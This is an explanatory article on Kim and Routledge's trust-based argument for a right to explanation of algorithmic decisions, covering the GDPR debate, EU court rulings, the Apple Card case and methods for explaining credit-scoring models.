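# Kim and Routledge's trust-based argument for a right to explanation of algorithmic decisions

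## The legal dispute over explanations of automated decisions, 2016 to 2026

A right to explanation is a person's claim to learn how and why an algorithm made a decision about them or used their data. Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022) that people have this right morally, whether or not a statute grants it. They base the right on informed consent, which they understand as a company's invitation to trust it with a person's data. They started from a dispute among legal scholars over a European data protection law, and the law on such explanations has developed considerably since they wrote.

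### Machine-learned algorithms

Kim and Routledge define an algorithm as a set of rules and procedures that leads to a decision. Businesses have long used such rules, as when a bank lends only to people above a certain income. Kim and Routledge write about a newer kind of algorithm, whose rules nobody writes by hand. Programmers supply code and a large body of data, and the code searches the data for rules that fit past cases. The code and data together produce the algorithm. Later, an individual *i* provides some input, *x<sub>i</sub>*, and the algorithm uses it to produce a decision with an effect, *y<sub>i</sub>*, on that individual. When someone applies for a credit card on a phone, for example, the form is the input and the credit limit or refusal is the result, with little or no human involvement.

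A company can describe how its algorithm works in general without explaining a particular decision. This happened with the Apple Card, which Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife Jamie's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher than his. Apple's customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs then stated that it does not base decisions on factors like gender. This statement describes how the system treats applicants in general, but it does not explain Jamie Hansson's limit. It also does not rule out discrimination, since a machine-learned algorithm can disadvantage women without using gender as an input.

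### What the GDPR provides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It places duties on controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, and gives rights to data subjects, the people whose data they process. The passages that matter here are these:

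- Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to notify people of automated decision-making and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with its significance and likely consequences for them.
- Article 15 lets a person ask the controller for the same information.
- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, for decisions that EU or national law authorises, and for explicit consent. Where a controller relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.
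- Recital 71, part of the preamble, repeats those safeguards and adds another: an explanation of the decision reached.

Much of the dispute is about that addition. Recitals help readers interpret the articles, and lawyers usually regard them as non-binding, although Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, point out that practice differs between countries. The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, had already given people a right to know the logic of automatic processing, but hardly anyone had litigated it, so there was almost no case law to help.

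The word "solely" in Article 22 also created a possible loophole, because a company might avoid the article by having an employee approve each result. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in their 2017 guidelines. According to Rijo's summary in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), Article 22 still applies when a reviewer approves every score without scrutiny.

### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

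Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in a 2016 workshop paper that the GDPR would create a right to explanation, but they did not elaborate much. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi responded in 2017 with a paper whose title says that the right does not exist in the regulation. Kim and Routledge's title is evidently a reply to that title.

Wachter and colleagues sorted explanations by content and by timing. An explanation may describe the system's functionality, such as its criteria, decision trees or classification structures, or it may account for a specific decision, for instance by giving the weight of each feature in a person's case or the profile group in which the system placed them. Kim and Routledge call the first type generic and the second specific. Either type may be given after the decision (ex post), but only a generic explanation can be given before it (ex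 ante), because the reasons for a specific decision don't exist until it is made. There are therefore three possible kinds: ex ante generic, ex post generic and ex post specific.

| Kind of explanation | What it describes | What a credit card applicant might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante generic | How the system works for everyone, before a decision | The types of data the issuer will use to set limits |
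| Ex post generic | How the system works for everyone, after a decision | The issuer's general method, including any change to it since the application |
| Ex post specific | Why the system reached this decision | Which facts about the applicant lowered the limit, and by how much |

Kim and Routledge note that an ex post generic explanation may differ from the ex ante one, because a system's logic can change during training or processing.

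Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR grants a right only to ex ante generic explanations. On their reading, its provisions mainly govern what companies must do before they collect or process data, and the one clear mention of explaining a decision already reached is in the recital. They also inferred from the drafting history that legislators had moved this safeguard out of the binding text. Kim and Routledge observe that if they were right, the GDPR added little of moral interest, because an ex ante generic explanation is almost the same as the information companies have traditionally given people when asking for their consent.

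Later in 2017, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the opposite reading in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 are binding, and that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training. They would judge it by whether it helps her act, which at a minimum means understanding the decision well enough to exercise her rights, for example to judge whether she has a discrimination claim. They opposed fixing the form of explanation any further, because a rule that companies must always list the principal factors, for example, might exclude complex systems that could be explained usefully in another way. For the same reason, they thought it was a mistake to ask whether the right is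 to an explanation before or after a decision, or to an explanation of the system in general or of the particular decision.

They were also strict about technology that cannot supply an explanation, a limitation companies often raise. If the law requires an explanation, companies cannot lawfully use such technology.

The omission of a right to explanation from Article 22 is good evidence of what the legislators were willing to enact. Selbst and Powles call the recital an aid to interpretation, but that does not overcome this evidence. Their argument from the article's purpose is stronger. Article 22 gives people a right to contest certain decisions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so knowing only how the system works in general. Kim and Routledge do not try to settle the legal question because their own question is a moral one.

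Edwards and Veale doubted that the answer mattered much. They wrote that few significant decisions are fully automated, and that few people have the time and persistence to use the data rights they already hold. Bias may also show up only across a whole population of users, so explaining a single case would not reveal it. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the right gives an illusion of remedy. They found a better model in France, where a 2016 law covering only public bodies lets people ask how an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them, including, where appropriate, the weights it applied to their situation.

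### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since decided much of this dispute. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Credit agencies therefore came under Article 22 of the GDPR, along with the lenders they serve.

The case on explanations began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CK asked how the agency had assessed her. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her the meaningful information the GDPR requires. In February 2022, the Administrative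 Court of Vienna referred the case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), to the Court of Justice of the European Union to establish exactly what information the agency had to give her.

The judgment came on 27 February 2025. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Disclosing the algorithm or describing every computational step does not satisfy this duty, because the result would not be intelligible. A controller might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome, for example that a somewhat higher income would have led to approval.

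In the terms used in 2017, this is a right to an ex post specific explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had said the GDPR does not provide. The Court reasons, much as Selbst and Powles did, that what a person must be told depends on what they need to know to contest the decision.

Companies can no longer answer a request simply by claiming trade secrecy. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's protected data must submit the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the requester may see. National law may not exclude access in every case involving a trade secret. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that the Court also ruled on the Austrian provision at issue, section 4(6) of the country's Data Protection Act. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the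 judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply compliant information.

Ljubiša Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that the judgment may calm people down without helping them to contest decisions. The Court excluded information too technical for a lay person, such as the mathematical formula, and Metikoš considers training data excluded too. This leaves the company to select and write the explanation, although it has an interest in avoiding blame. Many explanations of complex models are also approximations, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same model. A company can also use the trade secret procedure to delay, because it sends disputes to overburdened authorities. Metikoš adds that a courteous but useless explanation might still satisfy people, since research on procedural justice indicates that they value a procedure that gives them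 a voice even when it has no effect on the outcome.

Metikoš goes a little too far in complaining that the GDPR gives no right to an *accurate* explanation, because a company that misdescribes its method has not described the procedure it "actually applied" and so has not complied. The main difficulty is detecting a false description, since the person who receives a plain-language account usually cannot check it. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful about the same judgment, which it reads as requiring enough detail for people to recognise a possible infringement and complain about it. National courts and authorities will determine which reading holds in practice.

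### The AI Act and other laws

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk, contains a separate right to explanation in Article 86 (current text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must provide them. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include systems for recruitment and creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

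Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require a decision to be *solely* automated, so it covers a loan officer's decision that relies on a high-risk system's score. But it applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, so BEUC reads it as not applying where the GDPR's right to explanation does.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as the article's date of application. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main rules on Annex III systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. The amendments do not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so going by the Act's wording, it has applied since August 2026.

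However, the postponed rules include the one that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a deployer could answer a request made before December 2027 by saying that its system does not yet count as high-risk. The amended Act also generally exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use by that date unless the design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Few people, then, are likely to get much from Article 86 for some time.

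Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose provisions apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers in the EU can also ask for a comprehensible explanation, human intervention and a review when automated processing is used to assess their creditworthiness. SmarterArticles notes that the processing need only be *involved* in the assessment.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires financial firms to give customers the reasons for their credit decisions, as Kim and Routledge mention when discussing the Apple Card. California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and Rijo reports that the duties apply from 1 January 2027. The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of Article 22, and since February 2026 it has allowed significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve especially sensitive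 data such as health records.

### The question the law leaves open

Whether a person can demand an explanation therefore depends on where they live, what kind of decision it was and when the company made it. Kim and Routledge noticed that scholars on both sides in 2017 assumed people ought to have a right to explanation, though hardly anyone had said why. Even those who found no such right in the GDPR criticised it for lacking one, which suggests that they shared the assumption.

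Some reasons for a right to explanation can be found in the laws themselves. Selbst and Powles value explanation chiefly because it helps people use their other rights. They acknowledge that it may also matter for a person's autonomy, but they fear that so vague an interest would lose out to concrete ones such as trade secrecy. In American credit law, the reason is equal treatment. Both reasons suit a rejected loan applicant, but they fit less well when a company uses someone's data to target advertising. Article 22 mostly does not cover such targeting, and the person may have no refusal to contest and no unequal treatment to complain of. Kim and Routledge accept that fairness supports a right to explanation in matters like credit, and they propose trust as a further ground that would extend the right to cases like targeted advertising.

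## From a privacy argument in 2018 to a trust argument in 2022

Kim and Routledge first defended the right to explanation as a protection for privacy in their 2018 IEEE conference paper, *Informational Privacy, A Right to Explanation, and Interpretable AI*. They wrote that businesses increasingly use secret algorithms and infringe people's informational privacy. They argued that the best protection is a right to explanation wherever an algorithm makes or assists with a decision that affects people.

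Privacy is a natural reason to limit what a company collects or shares, but it is less obvious why someone who agreed to hand over her data should be able to ask later what the company did with it. In the 2022 article, which addresses that question, Kim and Routledge now rely mainly on trust. Privacy still matters because companies need consent for data within what they call the "privacy zone".

### The argument in outline

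Kim and Routledge sketch the later argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. When algorithms make decisions using people's data, informed consent is incomplete without an assurance of trust, especially if the uses are secondary, outside the original context or unpredictable.
2. A company's readiness to respect a right to ex post explanation is unique in helping to give people this assurance.

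Kim and Routledge conclude that a right to ex post explanation uniquely helps to complete informed consent. By asking for consent, a company gives an assurance of trust, which is a commitment to answer for what it later does with the data.

This conclusion is only about what completes consent. To show that people have the right, the argument also needs a duty on companies to obtain complete consent. Kim and Routledge separately state that a company that collects or processes personal data must obtain informed consent, unless there are specific and acceptable reasons not to.

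### Consent to uses that nobody can foresee

The traditional definition of consent has three parts: A consents to B's doing φ to A. Kim and Routledge add a fourth, the explanation ψ under which A consents. When someone applies for a credit card, A is the applicant, B is the issuer, φ is the issuer's processing of her data, and ψ is what the issuer told her beforehand about which data it would collect and how it would use them.

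A's consent permits B to do φ in accordance with ψ, but only if the permission was A's to give and B needed it. Nobody can consent to become a slave, for example, and a co-owner of a bicycle does not need the other owner's consent to ride it. A must also be competent, choose voluntarily and be reasonably well informed. Because ψ is part of the consent, a right to an ex ante explanation follows directly, but a right to an ex post explanation does not.

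Consent is usually valued for the sake of autonomy, or self-government. Kim and Routledge think this reason is insufficient when nobody can describe φ in advance. Since nobody writes a machine-learned algorithm's rules by hand, companies often cannot say beforehand which data will matter or what the system will infer. An algorithm may also come to discriminate even if its programmers were not negligent. Kim and Routledge argue that the quality of consent matters too, so it is not enough for a person to agree to whatever happens. They cite the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which made each researcher personally responsible for checking the quality of consent.

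Kim and Routledge take much of this criticism from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, quoting her remark that the "quest for perfect specificity" in consent "is doomed to fail". They add in brackets that she means specificity in advance. But the reason O'Neill gives in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) is that any description can be expanded endlessly. Another of her points fits their case better. Consent to one description of an act does not carry over to other descriptions, even where one implies the other. At Alder Hey, a British hospital, some parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs, although organs consist of tissue. Similarly, a user who agrees to "personalised content" has not agreed to every inference that personalisation involves.

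O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, had already applied this criticism to large databases, where she thought people would fail to understand what they were agreeing to, however hard they tried. She thought consent could still give people reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. To provide this assurance, she argued, those who seek consent should offer a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw, which together give people "in effect a veto". James Wilson's *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* (2007) accepts her criticism of autonomy but finds her alternative inadequate.

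### Asking for consent as an invitation to trust

Kim and Routledge suggest that when a company asks people to consent to uses of their data that it cannot describe, it is asking them to trust it. On the usual analysis, trusting someone means accepting a risk by relying on their discretion, and expecting both competence and some positive commitment from them. Philosophers disagree about what this commitment is. On the goodwill account, which goes back to Annette Baier, it is care for the person who trusts. This account suits trust between friends and within families, but customers cannot reasonably expect a data company to care about them.

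Kim and Routledge therefore adopt the participant stance account of trust, citing Richard Holton, among others. On this view, to trust someone is to hold them to expectations for which they are accountable. Like blame, trust makes sense only towards those we treat as answerable for what they do.

Asking for consent then works like making a promise. A person who makes a promise invites someone else to rely on it, and wrongs them by breaking it. A company that asks for consent invites people to trust it to follow the rules, and becomes accountable for that trust. Mark Zuckerberg described Facebook's data crisis of 2018, in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested data on 87 million users, as a "breach of trust", and Kim and Routledge think he was right. They argue that people cannot give informed consent in these settings unless the company invites their trust, and stress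 that this claim is conceptual, not empirical.

One difficulty with the comparison is that a promise normally commits a person to something definite, whereas terms of service may commit a company to very little. Some even require customers to give up the right to sue. Kim and Routledge could answer that a company which refuses to be accountable has not obtained valid consent. But that would imply that much everyday data processing happens without valid consent, which is a much larger conclusion than a right to explanation.

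For trust to be reasonable, people need both an invitation and evidence that the company will answer for its conduct. Kim and Routledge propose the company's readiness to give ex post explanations as that evidence. They divide these explanations into remedial ones, which their table labels "for redress", and updating ones, which it labels "for opt-out". Either kind may have to be both generic and specific.

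### Remedial explanations

A company owes a remedial explanation to someone it has harmed or wronged by using an algorithm. No company can guarantee that nothing will go wrong, but people can reasonably expect it to assure them that it will respond fairly if something does.

Kim and Routledge give two reasons why compensation without an explanation is not enough. First, without a specific account of what happened, the injured person cannot tell what needs to be put right or who is responsible for doing it. Second, a proper remedy normally includes an apology, which is not genuine unless it explains what the wrongdoer did, and blaming the algorithm does not meet that requirement. The explanation is the kind that a wrongdoer owes to a victim, so it need not interest a computer scientist.

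The point about apology is the more distinctive of the two, because a court or regulator can often establish who was responsible but cannot apologise on the company's behalf.

### Updating explanations

Updating explanations are harder to justify, because a company owes them on request to people it has not harmed. Kim and Routledge give the example of an MBA student who has spent a year looking for work through a job search engine. She reads that search results vary with a person's past activity online and that algorithms can discriminate. She has no evidence that the search engine has treated her badly, but she wants to know how it has used her data since she accepted its terms.

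Their main analogy is with stored tissue. A surgeon removes tissue from a consenting patient at time *t*<sub>1</sub>. At *t*<sub>2</sub>, researchers find a use for it that nobody could have described to her when she consented. Kim and Routledge hold that she should have a veto over the new use even if her consent covered research in general terms. Personal data are similar because companies find new uses for them after people agree to share them.

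The analogy best supports the right to an updating explanation when the data still identify the person. In the discussion printed with her 2003 paper, O'Neill called it absurd to insist on specific consent for later studies of anonymised data, and thought generic consent was enough with proper safeguards. A company that trains a model on anonymised records could make the same argument.

Kim and Routledge give three further reasons for this right:

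- Without it, the right to a remedial explanation is "nominal", because people who suspect a wrong have no means of finding out whether one occurred.
- Algorithms influence people whom they do not harm, for example by choosing the news and advertisements they see.
- Trust should change with the evidence. A user may have good reason to trust a company when she signs up and none a year later, and she needs information to tell the difference.

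They describe trust in this last respect as a "Bayesian attitude". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, helps to show what sort of explanation would be useful. Let T be the hypothesis that the company is trustworthy and E the explanation it gives:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a company is trustworthy. If a trustworthy company would give a particular explanation with probability 0.9 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.3, her confidence should rise to 0.75 when she receives it. If both would give it with probability 0.9, her confidence should stay at 0.5. An explanation is therefore evidence of trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy company would find it hard to give the same one. Checking is as important here as it is for the explanations European law now requires. Kim and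 Routledge require explanations to be intelligible and relevant, but they do not say how a user could verify one. O'Neill put more weight on verification and wanted people to have simple ways to check that what they had agreed to was what happened.

### What New York's regulator found about the Apple Card

Kim and Routledge use the Apple Card to illustrate the remedial right, and refer to Jamie Hansson as an applicant "who has been discriminated against". But the New York State Department of Financial Services had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or as a side effect of neutral rules, in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), published two months before their article appeared online. The department used regression analysis on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants to test whether women fared worse than men with equivalent credit characteristics.

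Goldman Sachs could also explain its decision on every applicant who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms, but their credit histories differed. In some cases, only one spouse was named on the mortgage.

These findings make the Hanssons' case a poor example of the remedial right, which depends on a harm or wrong that nobody has established. They do not quite settle the case, though. According to the report, the couple lived in a community property state, which New York is not, so the statistical analysis presumably excluded them.

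The case is a good example of the updating right. Jamie Hansson had a reasonable suspicion, and she needed an explanation to find out whether it was justified. The New York State Department of Financial Services criticised the lack of transparency towards customers and said that openness about credit terms "supports consumer trust". At first, customers had to wait six months to appeal against their terms. Within days of the complaints, the bank dropped this rule and raised her limit to match her husband's, but the increase did not explain why her limit had been lower.

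The investigation also reveals a gap in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, the Act requires lenders to give reasons only for refusing credit, not for the amount or terms they offer. Jamie Hansson received a card with a low limit, so on that reading the Act did not entitle her to an explanation. A moral right to an explanation would matter most to someone in her position.

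### Whether explanation is the only evidence

The premise that explanation is "unique" is stronger than what Kim and Routledge later defend. They call a company's readiness to explain a fitting, "although perhaps not exhaustive", sign of its commitment. They also suggest that the government could hold a right to explanation on the public's behalf, much as the US Food and Drug Administration assures patients by reviewing treatments before approval. Something like this happened with the Apple Card, where the bank explained its decisions to the regulator. O'Neill considered a similar arrangement, in which the public would approve the system for handling data and individuals would consent only to particular uses within it.

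If a regulator can provide the assurance, an individual's right to explanation is not strictly necessary. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that explanations give people something other assurances do not. A regulator can confirm that a company has obeyed the law, but it can't decide for someone whether she wants to go on supplying data. Kim and Routledge mention reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, in which users pick out pictures of traffic lights and may help to develop military drones by doing so. Someone who objects to that needs to know about it even if it is legal. With the weaker premise, the argument still gives a good reason for the right, but the right has to be weighed against alternatives such as independent audits.

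### Decisions that do not need consent

Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or a company justifiably does without it. This is a serious restriction, because tax authorities do not ask for consent before an algorithm selects people for an audit, and airports do not ask before selecting travellers for extra screening. Kim and Routledge raise the airport case only as a test for ex ante explanations. People in these situations may have a great deal at stake and usually cannot opt out. If they have a right to explanation, it must rest on something else, such as fairness.

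### Eyal's objection to basing consent on trust

The bioethicist Nir Eyal had criticised attempts to justify consent by appeal to trust almost a decade earlier. His *Using informed consent to save trust* (2012) examines what he calls the trust-promotion argument, which holds that medicine depends on public trust, that violations of consent endanger that trust, and that doctors should therefore respect consent. In one of his counterexamples, a patient has refused a beneficial drug, and a nurse slips it into his drip late at night while he sleeps. Nobody outside the medical team will ever know, so the act doesn't endanger public trust, but it still violates consent. Eyal adds that full disclosure can reduce trust, and that some people already trust doctors too much.

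Most of this does not apply to Kim and Routledge's argument. Eyal discusses trust as a means to good social results, and expressly distinguishes this from arguments that consent honours a patient's trust for its own sake. A company that secretly misuses data breaks the commitment it made when it asked for consent, whether or not anyone finds out. An explanation might lower trust, but that does not matter to Kim and Routledge because they want trust to be reasonable rather than high.

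One of Eyal's objections does apply. He points out that doctors need patients' trust only because they may not force treatment on them, so the need for trust presupposes some duty to obtain consent. Kim and Routledge also start from such a duty, so trust cannot be its deepest justification. Their argument is not circular, because they use trust to work out what consent requires, not to show that it is required. But something else has to support the duty, perhaps autonomy or O'Neill's concern with deception and coercion.

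Treating the claim as conceptual also creates a problem, because people often accept the terms of companies they distrust. Kim and Routledge would have to say that these people have not given genuine informed consent, and a critic who thinks that understanding and free choice are enough for consent has no reason to agree.

### Existing rights, doctors and shareholders

A right to explanation may follow more simply from other rights. If people have a right to withdraw from a service, they need updating explanations to exercise it, and if they have a right to fair compensation, they need remedial ones. Kim and Routledge reply that this argument is compatible with their account but does not show why people should have those other rights. They also think that relying on existing rights encourages companies to disclose facts in bulk, which helps users no more than a full list of medical facts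 helps a patient judge her doctor. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing because Selbst and Powles started from existing rights and still judged explanations by whether they help a person act.

Critics may also doubt the comparison with medicine, since doctors have professional duties that companies lack. Kim and Routledge answer that a major source of those duties is the patient's trust, and that people similarly entrust their data to companies. Medicine itself took decades to develop its present ethical institutions.

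Kim and Routledge are not entirely consistent about the medical analogy. When criticising the autonomy account, they write that doctors cannot describe risks sufficiently in advance, but when explaining what is special about algorithms, they write that a doctor typically can give a reasonably complete explanation beforehand. For this reason, stored tissue is a better comparison than surgery. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, also find the medical model imperfect, because it grew out of a relationship between one doctor and one patient. They think it suits explanations of individual decisions better than accounts of a whole system, but they still advise offering explanations routinely and not only when something goes wrong, which favours the updating right.

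Kim and Routledge also compare people who supply data to company shareholders. Shareholders do not control the firm's assets directly and must rely on its managers, so the law gives them rights to information, including regular updates. Kim and Routledge find no transfer of property in online consent forms, so they argue that people who supply data have not sold it but only allowed the company to use it.

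Kim and Routledge's comparison with shareholders supports generic explanations but not the specific ones they also need, because shareholders' meetings and financial reports give everyone the same information. The comparison also supports more than they need, because directors must act in the shareholders' interests. If companies owed that kind of loyalty to the people whose data they hold, they would owe far more than the accountability that the participant stance account describes.

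### Companies whose business breaches trust

The last objection concerns companies that profit from selling personal data without transparency and manipulating people's emotions. If breaches of trust are central to a company's business, it is doubtful that anyone could reasonably trust it, whatever it explained. Kim and Routledge admit that a right to explanation cannot fundamentally solve this problem, but they call the right "a useful starting point" because a user who learns how a company has treated her data can better decide how far to trust it.

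This reply is modest but consistent, since evidence can justify distrust as well as trust. However, it makes the right depend on a real opportunity to leave. O'Neill paired access to further information with the ability to withdraw consent, but noted that some things cannot be undone, such as the removal of a patient's appendix. Data that a company has already sold or used to train a model may be just as hard to take back.

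## What companies would have to explain, and whether AI systems allow it

Kim and Routledge ask companies to disclose little before a decision. At minimum, a company must say that an algorithm is involved, which people may not realize if they assume that everyone sees the same search results. It need not mention every algorithm it runs, only those that matter to whether people should trust it. For example, it need not explain how a wireless network bundles data, just as a surgeon need not explain how the hospital collects its rubbish. After a decision, people are entitled to more detail, which Kim and Routledge describe using a simple model of a credit card issuer.

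### A linear credit score

In a linear model, an applicant's score is the sum of each characteristic multiplied by its weight:

y<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>0</sub>x<sub>i,0</sub> + … + β<sub>k</sub>x<sub>i,k</sub> + … + β<sub>K</sub>x<sub>i,K</sub>

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the score of applicant *i*, x<sub>i,k</sub> is the applicant's value for characteristic *k*, and β<sub>k</sub> is that characteristic's weight, learned from the training data. There may be thousands of weights. To make them comparable, the issuer first standardises each characteristic to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in the training data. A value of -2.5 then means 2.5 standard deviations below average.

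A generic explanation lists the characteristics with the largest weights, positive or negative. Kim and Routledge suggest listing five or ten, because a full list would not inform anyone and would reveal the company's model. The company might group related characteristics, such as salary, hourly wages and bonuses, under "income". A specific explanation lists the characteristics with the largest products of weight and value, β<sub>k</sub>x<sub>i,k</sub>, which Kim and Routledge call their "impact".

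The following figures are invented. The issuer refuses any applicant who scores below 0. Credit age is how long the applicant has had credit.

| Characteristic | Weight | Applicant's value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Missed payments | -0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit age | 0.3 | -2.5 | -0.75 |
| **Score** | | | **-0.63** |

The issuer refuses this applicant. In the generic explanation, income comes first and credit age last. In the specific explanation, credit age comes first because her credit history is unusually short. Her income helped slightly, and her missed payments made no difference because she had an average number. If she received only the generic explanation, she might reasonably but wrongly conclude that her income was the problem.

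Kim and Routledge warn that a literal list of weights is inadequate if it hides a deeper explanation, for example that the model discriminates against women through a correlation in the data. Suppose women in the example tend to have shorter credit histories because their husbands opened the family's accounts. The weight on credit age would then lower women's scores, although sex is not an input. Neither the list of weights nor the specific explanation would reveal this. Someone has to compare the results of many women and men, as New York's regulator did with the Apple Card. A company therefore cannot know that its explanation is adequate until it has made this comparison.

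### Who is owed an explanation

Kim and Routledge distinguish three types of data subject by how the use of data affects them, and vary what the company owes accordingly.

| Data subject | Example | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | An applicant whom a credit algorithm treats unfairly | Remedial and updating explanations, both specific |
| Influenced but not harmed | A user who sees targeted advertisements | An updating explanation, moderately specific |
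| Only contributed data | A user whose reCAPTCHA answers help to train another system | An updating explanation, less specific |

From October 2019, Facebook told users who asked why they were seeing an advertisement that, for instance, they were on a list that a certain organisation had uploaded on a certain date. Kim and Routledge call this explanation better than nothing but not specific enough to be meaningful.

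This scheme gives the most specific explanations only to people who have been harmed, but someone in Jamie Hansson's position needs such an explanation to find out whether she was harmed.

People who only contribute data present another difficulty. Removing one person's record from a data set of a billion would barely change the model's weights, so there is almost nothing to say about that record's effect. Kim and Routledge concede that this seems to make a specific explanation pointless. However, the reCAPTCHA user who objects to military drones does not need to know this effect. A company with adequate records can still tell her who received her data and for what purpose.

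Kim and Routledge also ask whether users should be told about payments from other companies, such as the fee for a sponsored link, and note that medicine and financial advice often require such disclosure. They leave the question open, but their argument favours disclosure, since a payment that changes what people see is relevant to how much they should trust the results.

### Why non-linear models are harder

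Many machine-learned models are not linear. In a deep neural network, the effect of one input depends on all the others, so there is no single weight to report for each input.

Suppose the issuer's score were income *multiplied by* credit age. The same applicant would score 0.2 × -2.5 = -0.5. Setting either her income or her credit age to the average, 0, would remove the whole -0.5. Each input therefore seems responsible for the entire result. Nothing in the model determines how to divide the -0.5 between them, so any split is a convention.

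Explainable AI methods supply such conventions. SHAP, one of the most widely used, treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, it averages the effect of adding each input across all possible subsets of the others. This gives the same products as the table in the linear example, and -0.25 each for income and credit age in the multiplied example.

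*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, LIME, which makes small changes to a person's data, records how the model's output changes and fits a linear model to the results. Near this applicant's data, the fitted weights would be about -2.5 for income and 0.2 for credit age, making income look far more important. SHAP and LIME differ here because SHAP compares the applicant with an average one, while LIME measures how the score responds to small changes. A person who receives only one of these explanations cannot know that the other would have emphasized a different factor.

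A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the data that would have reversed the decision, so it doesn't require dividing up the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested this form of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. But one decision usually has many counterfactuals. In the linear example, the issuer would have approved the applicant if her credit age had been -0.4, or if her income had been 1.25. Both statements are true, but the second doesn't mention credit age, the characteristic that counted against her.

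A rule that requires only a true counterfactual explanation leaves the company much choice over which one to give. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of the applicant's age. The bank could say that it would have approved someone five to ten years younger, or that it would have approved the applicant with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. The second explanation gives the applicant advice they can follow, but it conceals possible age discrimination and makes the applicant seem responsible for the refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should first help people understand the decision, and only then offer advice.

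### Research on what makes an explanation good

Kim and Routledge accept that they cannot resolve the difficulties of explaining complex models. They ask researchers to define what makes an explanation good and then test this with different kinds of users. Possible criteria include how well people understand a decision, how well they think they understand it, and how fair or trustworthy it seems to them. An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another, and the trust argument gives a reason to put actual understanding first.

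Kim had already helped begin this research in *Good Explanation for Algorithmic Transparency* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which combined ideas from philosophy, psychology and computer science into a framework for comparing explanations. The framework drew on pragmatic theories of explanation, which hold that a good explanation depends on the recipient's goals.

Carnegie Mellon University's *New Framework Helps Consumers Understand Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes their experiment, in which 1,205 American adults imagined applying for a car loan. The researchers randomly told each person that the bank had approved or rejected the application, and gave them either no explanation or one of several kinds. Participants then rated what they were told for understanding, intuitiveness, fairness and satisfaction.

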